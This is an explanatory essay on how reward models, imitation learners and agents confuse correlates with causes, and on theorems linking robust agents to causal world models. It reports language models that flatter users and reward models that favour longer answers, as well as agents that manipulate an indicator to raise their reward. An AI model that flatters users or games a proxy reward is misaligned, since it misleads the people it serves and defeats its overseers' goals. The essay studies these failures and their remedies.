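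One test used questions in which the user suggests an answer. Wang and colleagues arranged the data so that "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected one 20%. After ordinary training, the language model flattered the user in all 50 sampled answers to 92.67% of test questions. The first version of the penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the second to 19.78%. This fits how they built the data, because the phrase went with correct answers. A good reward model should therefore score answers with and without it differently overall, but not among the preferred answers alone.

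The second version did badly at a different task, classifying film reviews. When Wang and colleagues trained models on data in which positive reviews always mentioned a certain topic, the second version was about 58% to 61% accurate, compared with 74% for ordinary training and 88% for the first version. Someone also has to name the feature to ignore. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean the user's belief about what is true.

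Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the correlate. Their network splits its internal summary of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from the first. An extra component is trained to predict preferences from the second part, while the network is trained to make that prediction fail, so that nothing in the second part predicts preferences. They report better reward models and less sensitivity to length and flattery on mathematical and conversational tasks.

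It isn't clear why this should separate causes from correlates. Length predicts preferences, so training that removes predictive information from the second part would tend to move length into the first part, which sets the score. Another term in the training objective limits how much the first part can hold, which may be what reduces reliance on length. With a single set of passively collected preferences, any such procedure can fail to distinguish a feature people care about from one that merely goes with it.

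### Training on edited answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds altered answers to the reward model's training data. A separate language model lists what makes an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these points, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher. This approximates an experiment on one cause of quality at a time.

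A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. So the method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer helps with that question, so the reward model learns that a difference in length or style alone should not change the reward.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the accuracy of one 9-billion-parameter model rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. It rose by between 8 and 10 points on safety, on reasoning and on a harder set of chat questions, but slipped from 97.9% to 97.5% on ordinary chat. On versions of the test with paraphrases or irrelevant additions, accuracy was still about 20% lower, compared with about 22% lower for a rival method. Srivastava and colleagues prove that such edits can recover the true causes of reward even among many irrelevant features, but the proof assumes that the relevant features don't cause the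 irrelevant ones. In our running example, informativeness causes length, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

They tested the effect on a language model's answers only by best-of-n sampling. The language model wrote 32 answers per question, and each reward model chose one. A judge preferred the new reward model's choice in 44.8% of cases and the standard one's in 21.9%. This is a milder test than reinforcement learning, which can find kinds of answer that no sample of 32 from the unchanged model would contain.

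*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that combining several reward models seems to make the resulting language models more robust but doesn't eliminate the problem. Reward models trained on the same preferences can all give longer responses higher scores.

### Collecting new comparisons

Developers can also retrain the reward model during training, using people's comparisons of the language model's new answers. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into k such rounds raises the final true score by β d log k. This offsets part of the later fall but none of the early shortfall, where they would expect a causal failure to show up.

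Their estimate assumes that α stays the same from round to round, but padding may change it. Suppose training pads some answers much more than others, adding 9 to the variance of length. Length is then a poor guide to informativeness in the new comparisons, and its weight in the best estimate falls from 0.33 to about 0.05. If training instead adds the same amount to every answer, the new comparisons look like the old ones and the weight stays at 0.33. Raters would then have to compare padded and unpadded versions of the same answer, which requires someone to have thought of length as a possible problem.

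## Does more training data teach a system which variables are causes?

Imitation learning trains a system to act by predicting what an expert would do. Like a reward model, the system can pick up a correlate of what it should learn, and extra information can make this worse. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two networks trained to drive from recordings of a human driver. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions accurately, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when a dashboard light is on, but that light comes on because the driver is braking.

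Suppose a pedestrian crosses once in every 100 frames of video and takes 10 frames to cross, and the light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" then agrees with the driver in 98 of every 100 frames. It fails only in the first frame of a crossing, when the light is still off, and in the first frame afterwards, when the light is still on. But once the network is driving, the light depends on the network's own braking. The light is off at the start, so a network following this rule never brakes, and the light never comes on.

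De Haan and colleagues tested this on five tasks: getting a car up a hill, making a simulated robot hop, and three Atari games. For each task, one network received the usual input and another also received the expert's previous action. Both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't trained on. With more demonstrations, the first network's score approached the expert's. The second network needed many more demonstrations to catch up, or never did. In Pong, the second network predicted the expert's actions better than the first but played worse.

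They also cite an earlier experiment with driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted the expert's driving better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied almost as much as their averages, so the difference in distance is more convincing.

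### Finding the causes by intervening

Each of n input variables may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train a single network with a switch for each variable that hides the variable when off. Because training sets the switches at random, the network learns a policy for every combination.

To find the right combination, they run the network with different switch settings and record the total reward each one earns. They use these results to estimate a weight for each switch, then try settings with high weights more often. Pong has 30 variables, so there are over a billion combinations but only 30 weights to estimate. Alternatively, they find the situations in which policies with different switch settings disagree most and ask the expert what to do there.

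On the hill and hopping tasks, the first method found the true causes within tens of attempts. On Pong and one other Atari game, it did as well as a network that had never seen the previous action. Asking the expert worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games. Both methods need inputs that already correspond to separate variables. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the variables in the hill task, the score after asking the expert fell from −140 to −165. They had added the misleading correlate to every task, and left more realistic settings to future work.

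Both methods rely on information that the recordings don't contain, either a reward or an expert who answers questions.

### The argument that scaling won't help

Developers train large language models in much the same way, by having them predict what people wrote. An argument from the time of GPT-3, an early large language model, is that doing this with more data and larger networks may still leave them causally confused. It has four premises:

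1. Developers train a model to make its average prediction error as small as possible on a fixed collection of data.
2. The model's inputs leave out some causes of what it predicts.
3. When a cause is missing, the best prediction from the other inputs depends on how common that cause was in the data. The prediction will be wrong where the cause is more or less common.
4. People will use the model to act, and its actions will create situations that the data don't cover.

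If all four hold, a model can make bad predictions about the effects of its own actions however much data it has seen.

Suppose people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy ones, and buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of cloudy ones. Shorts have no effect on ice cream purchases. The model sees only the shorts and the ice cream, not the weather. Half of its data come from a town where 90% of days are sunny, and half from a town where 10% are.

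| | Sunny town | Cloudy town | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ice cream when someone is wearing shorts | 89% | 56% | 83% |
| Chance of ice cream if everyone has to wear shorts | 83.5% | 31.5% | 57.5% |

A model trained on all the data will predict 83% in both towns, which is too low in the sunny town and much too high in the cloudy one. A million more days from the same two towns would not change this. If the data record which town each day comes from, the model can learn the correct 89% and 56%. But giving away shorts still wouldn't help a shop in the cloudy town sell ice cream, because the chance would be 31.5% with or without the shorts.

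### Replies to the argument

Written text contains much more information about causes than a record of clothes and purchases does. People write that they bought ice cream because it was hot, and scientific papers explain what causes tides and mould. Most people also learned science from books rather than by running experiments. A model that predicts such text well might therefore learn many causal facts, perhaps including what would happen if a model like itself started to act.

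Defenders of the argument accept that models will learn to imitate how people talk about causes. They doubt that models will do so reliably in unfamiliar situations, or that models will use the causal facts they can state when reasoning about something else. Knowing how to adjust for a common cause also doesn't help if nobody recorded that cause.

Another reply is that larger models compress their data better, and the true causal structure is often the shortest description. Suppose the data come from 100 towns. A model without sunshine needs three numbers per town to describe how shorts and ice cream go together, or 300 in all. A model with sunshine needs one number per town, the share of sunny days, plus four numbers that apply to every town, or 104 in all. But with data from only one town, the model without sunshine is shorter, at three numbers against five. The reply therefore works only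 if the data cover varied conditions and the model can tell them apart.

A network can work out that something unseen affects both shorts and ice cream even if its training data never mentions sunshine, much as Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors long before anyone had seen a gene. Those who doubt that more data is enough answer that a network can guess at hidden causes but can't confirm which guess is right from unlabelled, passive data, whereas Mendel ran experiments. A model may also learn the true causes and keep the misleading correlations, because both reduce its prediction error. Its behaviour then depends on which it uses when it acts.

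Further training after release, which some people expect to correct these errors, won't do so if the model only learns to predict new records. In the cloudy town, such training would move the model's estimate from 83% to 56%, the rate among people who chose to wear shorts. To learn the 31.5%, the model would have to train on what happens after someone hands out shorts. Defenders agree that training a model on the results of its own actions could help, but consider it an open question whether developers can do enough of it. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* forecasts continued progress if companies learn to train models on their ongoing interactions with users and the world.

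### Scale and imitation in video games

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested the effect of scale on imitation directly. They began with a small version of the brake-light problem. The network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on, and three random numbers. It learns from a driver who always brakes for obstacles and never otherwise. They measured how causal a network was by

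c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

which grows without limit as the network learns to ignore the light. Every network with at least one non-linear layer learned approximately the right rule, and deeper networks learned it faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although it could represent the rule. This is odd, because in theory a linear network should get there eventually, so the result may say more about speed than about what such a network can learn.

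The large-scale test used about 7,000 hours of recordings of people playing many 3D video games. The networks had between 150 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Their inputs were the screen and the player's past actions, so a network could learn to repeat the last action instead of using the screen. To measure how much a network relied on the screen, Yue and colleagues replaced some of the images with images from other scenes in the same game, kept the past actions the same, and calculated how much the predicted actions changed. The change was generally larger for larger networks and for networks trained on more data, except with the smallest data set of 30 million frames.

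This is good evidence that scale makes networks copy their own past actions less. It is weaker evidence that they learn causes, because the brake light is also part of the image. A network that brakes for the light would also get a high score, because its predictions would change a lot when the image changed. The score also kept rising after the networks had begun to overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on new data. Human judges preferred the largest network's play. They didn't know which network they were watching, but they were the researchers themselves.

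The training data weren't entirely passive either. In less than 1% of them, a trained network played until it got stuck, and then a person took over. These recordings show what to do in situations that the network's own mistakes created, which is part of what de Haan and colleagues got by asking the expert.

The toy result is consistent with the argument against scaling, because the argument's second premise doesn't hold there. The obstacle is visible, and the true rule predicts the driver perfectly. In the pedestrian example, the shortcut is wrong in 2 frames out of 100 and the true rule in none, so a network can reduce its error further by switching to the true rule. More data should make the switch easier, because it provides more examples of the rare frames in which the two rules disagree.

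### When the expert sees something the imitator can't

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), a simulated four-legged robot learns to navigate a maze by imitating an expert. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator doesn't, but it has a compass, whose reading depends on both the robot's direction and a hidden wind that also pushes the robot around. In the demonstrations, eastward gusts may make the compass point east at the times when the expert turns right, so an imitator learns to turn right when the compass points east, and it steers into walls when the wind changes.

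Tagor and colleagues ran several standard imitation methods on mazes like this, and their success rates were close to zero. Methods that ignored the compass did much better, so less information helped the imitator, as in the dashboard example. The two new methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average.

Ignoring the compass doesn't solve every problem. An older method that copies the expert's actions using the remaining variables reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, but 71% in a large one and 31% when a simulated humanoid had to walk through a maze. Its small errors led it to places that the demonstrations didn't cover, and it couldn't recover. The researchers also specified which variables the methods should ignore, using a causal graph of an environment they had built. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network could have learned which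 variables to ignore from more demonstrations.

In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) trained two versions of DQN on recordings of a skilled program playing Pong. DQN is the algorithm that pressed the barometer button in Ashton's experiment. The learners saw the rewards but not the opponent's side of the screen. The skilled program hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner and couldn't reach it, so centre shots looked better to the learners than they are. Neither version learned to play well.

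Their alternative assumes the worst about anything the recordings don't show. Leaving out the effect of a shot on later play, its lowest possible value is

(share of similar moments when the player chose the shot) × (average reward when it did) + (share when it didn't) × (lowest possible reward)

Suppose a shot earns 1 if it wins the point and 0 otherwise. In moments that look alike to the learner, the skilled player hits to the centre 30% of the time and wins 90% of those points. The player hits to the side the other 70% of the time and wins 60%. A simple comparison of win rates favours the centre. But the worst-case values are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the centre and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the side, so the cautious learner hits to the side. The same calculation gave the lower limit of 40% for the gym members. Li and colleagues applied the full version to twelve Atari games with hidden parts of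 the screen, and it consistently beat standard DQN.

The method avoids relying on the effect of a centre shot, which it can't learn from the recordings. This caution makes it favour the actions the skilled player took often, even when a rarer action is better.

### Copying the lucky

A policy can also fail when no variables are hidden and the data come from a perfect experiment. Some systems learn to act by predicting actions from outcomes. They train on records of past attempts, each labeled with its return, the total reward it earned. Given the current situation and a high return, such a system takes the actions that usually went with that return in the records.

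Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the problem with a choice between three actions. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is a worse gamble. The records come from choosing at random, so each action appears equally often. Among attempts that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the sure payment and one-third took the first gamble and won. A system that aims for a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns on average

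⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

The records contain enough information to choose correctly, since the returns for each action can be averaged. But the system uses P(action | return), while the correct choice depends on the average return after do(action). It copies the winners' choice to gamble but can't copy their luck, so it would get the same −0.17 even with infinitely many records.

Paster and colleagues prove that a system that has learned the recorded proportions exactly can reliably reach a goal with this approach if and only if knowing that an attempt reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. The gamble violates this condition, because if someone gambled and earned 1, the gamble must have paid off.

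Their remedy sorts the attempts into groups that depend on what the agent did but not on how chance events turned out. It then replaces each attempt's return with its group's average. In the gambling task, the groups could be the three actions, and only the sure payment has an average of 1. The corrected system earned 1.0, compared with −0.02 for the original. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it won about 80% of games and the original about 60%. Training the original system on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them didn't improve it. The remedy depends on learning how the environment behaves, so it may fail where that behavior is hard to predict.

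### A learner that makes its own data

A system that learns from its own actions can still mistake a correlate for a cause, as Ashton's experiment with the dog and the barometer showed. The dog receives a reward of 8 for walking in the sun without a coat, 4 for walking in the rain with one, and −8 for choosing wrongly. It loses 1 each time it waits or presses the button. After a natural high reading, the chance of sun is 82%, so walking without a coat earns 5.12 on average. When the dog presses the button to get a high reading, the chance of sun is 50% and the same walk earns an average of 0. Putting on the coat at a low reading would have earned an average of 1.84.

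DQN trained on 100,000 episodes and still pressed the button, while A2C learned to wait after only 20,000. More experience wouldn't help if Ashton is right that DQN's stored records mixed natural and forced readings. In another version, air pressure tended to stay the same from one period to the next, so the current weather gave a second clue to the pressure. DQN still pressed the button at low readings in most runs and averaged 0.87, against 3.58 for A2C. DQN found the best strategy in all ten runs when Ashton let it see the air pressure itself.

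## Must an agent that copes with change have learned a causal model?

The network that braked for a dashboard light did well on recordings but badly once it was driving. Richens and Everitt (2024) study the opposite case, a system that keeps doing well when conditions change. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, they prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that makes good decisions after every change in a large class must have learned which variables cause which. Such a system could distinguish variables that affect a goal from those that are only correlated with it.

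### Causal influence diagrams and regret

The theorems are about agents, meaning anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a firm or a program. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also has a decision node for the agent's choice and a utility node for its payoff. Arrows into the decision node come from the variables the agent can see when it chooses. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, given what it sees.

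Suppose a trader decides each morning whether to open her market stall. On a dry day, opening earns her 4 more than staying at home, and on a wet day it earns her 1 less. The season affects the air pressure, which affects both the chance of rain and the needle of her barometer. The diagram has two chains that meet at the payoff:

season → pressure → rain → payoff

pressure → needle → decision → payoff

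Half of all days are in winter. Pressure is low on 60% of winter days and 20% of summer days. It rains on 70% of low-pressure days and 20% of high-pressure days.

Regret is the average payoff of the best possible policy minus the average payoff of the agent's policy. On days with low pressure, opening earns on average 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 more than staying at home. If the pressure were always low, a trader who always stayed at home would have a regret of 0.5, and one who always opened would have a regret of zero.

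### What the theorems assume

Richens and Everitt consider distribution shifts that can be described as interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing the pressure at "low", adding 5 degrees to every temperature, or turning every "yes" into "no". A mixture applies one local intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The agent knows which mixture applies but has not practiced under it. The theorems require the agent to have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in its environment, including variables it can't see.

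There are two further assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything else that matters to the payoff, as opening a stall doesn't affect the weather. Most prediction tasks, such as labelling photographs, meet this assumption. The second is that no single policy is best under all conditions. This excludes tasks that one fixed rule can solve. A thermostat, for example, copes with any weather by heating the room when it is cold, so it needs no model of the weather.

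Richens and Everitt then prove three theorems:

1. If the agent's policy is optimal under every mixture, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of the payoff. An analyst who knows how the payoff depends on its direct causes can work them out.
2. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The errors in the probabilities shrink in proportion to the regret.
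3. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out the best policy after any of these shifts, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables.

The first two theorems hold for almost all causal influence diagrams, in the same sense of "almost all" as in the causal hierarchy theorem. An exception would be a diagram with a variable that changed how much the trader's takings varied from day to day but not their average. That variable would never affect her best decision, so it could never be inferred from her decisions.

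### Reading causes from decisions

The proof uses the point at which an agent changes its mind. Imagine that someone who controls the weather announces a plan to hold the pressure high with probability q, and otherwise to make it rain. The trader knows q but doesn't know which of the two will happen, and she can't see her barometer. Let D be how much more she would earn on average by opening than by staying at home if the pressure were held high. An analyst who is watching her doesn't know D. But the analyst does know that opening earns her 1 less when it rains, so opening is worth

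q × D + (1 − q) × (−1)

more than staying at home. When q is close to 0, rain is almost certain and she stays at home. If she starts to open at q = 0.25, the two choices must be equally good there. So 0.25 × D = 0.75, and D = 3.

The analyst can turn D into a probability. If p is the chance of rain when the pressure is held high, then D = 4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p, so D = 3 means that p is 20%. The analyst has learned the effect of an intervention on the weather only by watching when someone opens a stall. Repeating this with other variables gives the following results:

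| Held fixed by the weather-maker | Value of q at which she starts to open | D | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, at high | 0.25 | 3 | 20% |
| Pressure, at low | 0.67 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Season, at summer | 0.29 | 2.5 | 30% |
| Season, at winter | 0.40 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Needle, at high | 0.33 | 2 | 40% |
| Needle, at low | 0.33 | 2 | 40% |

Pressure and season affect the rain, but the needle doesn't. To find out whether the season affects rain directly, the analyst can hold the pressure fixed as well. The q at which the trader starts to open is then the same in summer and winter, so the season must affect rain only through the pressure. The analyst can also calculate that the pressure is low on 60% of winter days, because the chance of rain is 20% at high pressure, 70% at low pressure and 50% in winter overall.

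Richens and Everitt work backwards from the payoff in this way, one variable at a time. To estimate the switching point, they draw q at random many times and count how often the agent makes each choice. In the first row, the trader would stay at home in about a quarter of the draws.

The theorem also covers the needle, because when the trader can see it, it affects the payoff through her decision. She should use the reading on ordinary days but ignore it if she knows that someone is holding the needle. A trader with no regret under any shift must therefore distinguish between watching a barometer and pushing on one.

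### Agents that make mistakes

Suppose instead that the trader's regret is never more than 0.1. Under the first plan in the table, opening is worth 4q − 1 more than staying at home. She can make either choice when this difference is between −0.1 and 0.1, so she might start to open at any q from 0.225 to 0.275. From these values, the analyst would calculate a chance of rain between about 11% and 27%, when the true chance is 20%. An analyst who knew only that her regret was at most 0.1 might therefore miss a cause that changed the chance of rain by a few percentage points. Richens and Everitt accept that the analyst may recover a graph that lacks the weaker arrows.

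A trader who opens every day loses at most 1 compared with the best policy, even if it always rains, so she could meet a regret limit of 1 without knowing anything about the weather. We can infer what she knows from her decisions only if the limit is small compared with what is at stake.

Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on simulated agents in randomly generated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. The procedure recovered the causal models. They used 1,000 such environments to measure how the errors depended on the limit on regret.

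### Decisions that change the environment

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of the cases where causal Goodhart is a danger. A manager who orders overtime and a robot that presses a button both change the variables that determine their payoff. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such cases because they thought the assumption mainly simplified the proofs.

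In the NeurIPS paper *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of this result for agents whose actions affect their environment. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the whole causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

An earlier workshop version, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, shows what such a proof can require. In one example, an agent earns 1 if its yes-or-no decision matches a variable A, and 0 otherwise. Its decision affects a second variable, B, and the analyst wants to know whether B affects A. When the analyst holds B at 0, the agent chooses 0. The analyst then randomizes between holding B at 0 and forcing A to 1, where choosing 0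 earns 1 less than choosing 1. The agent switches when q, the probability of holding B at 0, is 5/7. At that point both choices earn the same on average, so choosing 0 must earn 0.4 more than choosing 1 when B is held at 0, which means that A is then 0 in 70% of cases. If holding B at 1 gives a different percentage, B affects A.

This version makes strong assumptions. The agent must be exactly optimal under every mixture. The analyst must already know the variables immediately around the decision, the arrows between them, and how the decision's direct effects depend on their causes. In another example, an agent controls a sprinkler and wants the grass to be wet without wasting water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. Here the analyst has to know every arrow in advance, including the one from the sprinkler to the grass, so the only thing left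 to recover is how often it rains in each month.

The procedure therefore takes the immediate effects of the agent's own action as given and recovers other parts of the model. An analyst would need a different method to find out whether an agent has learned that pressing a barometer's button changes only the reading.

### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many different goals in one environment. The agent sees the full state of the environment. The probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and the agent's action. A world model here is an estimate of those probabilities.

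Goals can have several steps, such as fetching a tool, then reaching a machine, then repairing it. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as repairing the machine or finding an engineer. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that if this holds for every goal of depth up to n, an analyst can work out each probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

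√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome that follows an action half of the time, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1 if the agent never falls short on goals of up to 51 steps. With a failure rate of 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.32, but goals of up to 501 steps would bring it back to 0.1. An agent that often fails must still have learned a good deal if it can pursue long enough goals.

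If an outcome has a 1% chance, the error limit for the 51-step agent is about 0.02, twice the outcome's probability. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to know that the outcome can happen. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions without having learned about a rare but disastrous side effect.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and its choice is evidence of which one it can achieve more reliably. In the goals that Nayebi (2026) describes in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the agent has to repeat one action n times in the same situation. Before starting, it commits to getting a certain result either at most k times or more than k times. If the result has a 30% chance and n is 50, the best commitment is "more than k" up to k = 14 and "at most k" from k = 15. The switch near 15 out of 50 shows that the chance is about 30%.

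The result doesn't cover short-sighted agents, because they need to know only which action is more likely to succeed, not how likely each one is. An agent that cares only about the next state will choose an action with a 90% chance of success over one with a 50% chance, and it will also choose a 2% chance over a 1% chance. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on such goals don't usefully narrow down the probabilities. An agent could therefore be excellent at getting an immediate reward without having a world model in their sense.

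### A fixed environment

In the market-stall example, the trader's payoff stayed the same while the environment changed. Richens and colleagues instead vary the goal and assume that the probabilities linking actions to outcomes stay the same. The agent's world model, in their sense, covers the effects of each of its own actions in that environment.

This knowledge helps an agent avoid causal Goodhart. If one of the agent's actions is to hold up a barometer needle, an accurate world model will predict that storms are as common after this action as without it. But the model may not predict what would happen if someone else changed the environment. Suppose a switch turns on two lamps. It may control both directly, or the second lamp may have a sensor that detects the light of the first. Pressing the switch lights both lamps either way, so an agent that can only press the switch would have the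 same world model in both cases. But covering the first lamp would turn off the second only if the second has the sensor.

Nayebi also notes that knowing how actions lead to the next state doesn't, in general, reveal the causal relations between variables at the same moment. Nor does it reveal what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. They may cure the same half, or one may cure only the patients the other doesn't. An agent could know both cure rates exactly without knowing whether a patient the first drug didn't cure should try the second.

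### Average performance and memory

The proofs of Richens and his co-authors require good performance in every case they cover. Nayebi requires only a low average regret over a set of test questions, and allows agents that sometimes choose at random. In each test, the agent bets on whether a result will follow an action. If the result has an 80% chance, the right bet wins 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, so the wrong bet loses three-quarters of what the agent could have won. If the average relative loss on such tests is 5%, the agent bets wrongly at most about 7% of the time. If the result has a 55% chance, the same average loss allows wrong bets up to about 27% of the time.

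Such an agent must predict well in clear-cut cases but can be vague about close ones. The bets also show only whether a result is more likely than not. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the result and entering lotteries with known chances of winning, much as the analyst compared the trader's unknown payoff with a known one.

These results also cover agents that can't see the whole state of the environment. Suppose a high needle usually means an 80% chance of a dry day, but somebody has reversed the scale, so a high needle now means a 20% chance. An agent that saw the reversal but forgot it will treat the two situations alike. If they are equally common, then however the agent bets, it will lose on average 37.5% of what it could have won. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with low enough regret must remember any difference in its past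 that changes which confident bet is right.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* for agents that aren't told which environment they are in. Suppose the trader is in one of two towns, one with an ordinary barometer and one with a reversed scale, and has to work out which from experience. In each town, she faces a decision where the wrong choice costs 10. If her expected payoff is within 1 of the best possible in both towns, she can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time in each. Her memory must then differ enough between the towns that someone inspecting it could guess the town correctly at least 90% of the time.

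If the wrong choice lowered her payoff by only 2, this argument would fail, because she could toss a coin in both towns and stay within 1 of the best payoff on average. An agent also doesn't need to distinguish environments that call for the same action, and it can remember which town it is in without knowing how that town works. Yamin and colleagues prove that an analyst could work out the effects of actions from the agent's memory, but their proof also assumes that the memory holds enough information to predict the agent's success at a range of additional goals.

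The 2026 results make the requirements on the agent more realistic, but what it must know depends on how it is tested. For example, an agent that has only encountered barometers nobody touches can have zero regret and still believe that raising the needle brings good weather.

### Do the theorems apply to real systems?

Nobody has shown that any real agent meets the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorems, and checking would be very hard. A yes-or-no variable has four possible local interventions: leave it alone, reverse it, set it to "yes" or set it to "no". An environment with ten such variables has about a million combinations of interventions, before counting mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep making good decisions there without practice,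 she has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. But even a good doctor can't cope with every possible change of this kind, though she copes with many.

Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which part. A trader who has coped with every change of season and pressure need not have learned the part about the needle.

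It is also unclear what it means to have "learned" a model. The theorems show that an analyst could calculate the causal model from the agent's policy, but not that the agent contains anything like a causal graph or can use the model for other purposes. A program could run the trader's stall from a stored list of the values of q in the table. An analyst can work out from the first entry, 0.25, that the chance of rain is 20% when the pressure is held high, but the program never calculates a chance of rain.

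Suppose the trader's earnings from opening on a dry day fall from 4 to 1. With a 20% chance of rain, opening is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 more than staying at home, so she should start to open at q = 0.625. A program that stored the chance of rain could work this out, but one that stored only the list would still start to open at q = 0.25. Richens and Everitt's third theorem shows that the causal model is *enough* to choose well under a new payoff, but an agent's policy can contain the information in that model without the agent being able to use it this way.

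The reply is that nobody could store such a list for a complicated environment. A system of limited size that chose well under millions of shifts would probably have to calculate its choices from something more compact, and a causal model is a good candidate. Richens and colleagues also point out that researchers who look for world models inside neural networks use a similar standard, since they too rely on recovering the model from the system. But those researchers usually recover it from the network's internal activity, which is better evidence of what the network uses than a calculation from its choices. The argument from size is persuasive for a system that copes with millions of shifts, but much weaker for one that has passed a few dozen tests.

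The theorems also don't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, because it can't do well without one. But they add that if the training data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't cope with all the shifts.

The gym records from earlier fit both a model in which signing everyone up would leave 80% of members healthy and one in which it would leave 50%. Suppose an insurer's discount pays for itself if more than 65% of members are healthy. If a rule then signs everyone up, a program should offer the discount under the first model but not the second, so training on the old records alone can't ensure the right decision.

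New data could help, even if they didn't record anyone's health. If many customers fell ill in an epidemic and membership then dropped, this would suggest that health affects membership, unless the epidemic kept people away from gyms for other reasons. Richens and Everitt note that predictors in general can sometimes learn the direction of an arrow by observing how the inputs change after a known shift. Without such data or some further assumption, their theorems give a reason for pessimism about training on passive records. We could work out the causal model from the behavior of an agent that coped with all the shifts, so if the records can't determine that model, no method of training on them alone can reliably produce such an agent.

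## What do tests show that trained networks and agents have learned?

Richens and Everitt's theorems don't establish what any real system has learned. Researchers have tested real systems in three ways. They have looked inside networks for a model of the process behind the data, then altered that model to see whether the output changes. They have put networks in conditions their training data didn't cover. They have also given networks causal problems to solve, sometimes letting them choose their own experiments.

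### The board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to continue records of games with a legal move. Each record was only a list of squares, so the network never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

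Knowing where the discs are would help to predict legal moves. To test whether the network computed the discs' positions, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact about the world from the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Their best probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

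A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers until the probe classified a white disc as black, and then let it finish its calculation. Its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They had to repeat the change in each later layer, because those layers partly reversed it.

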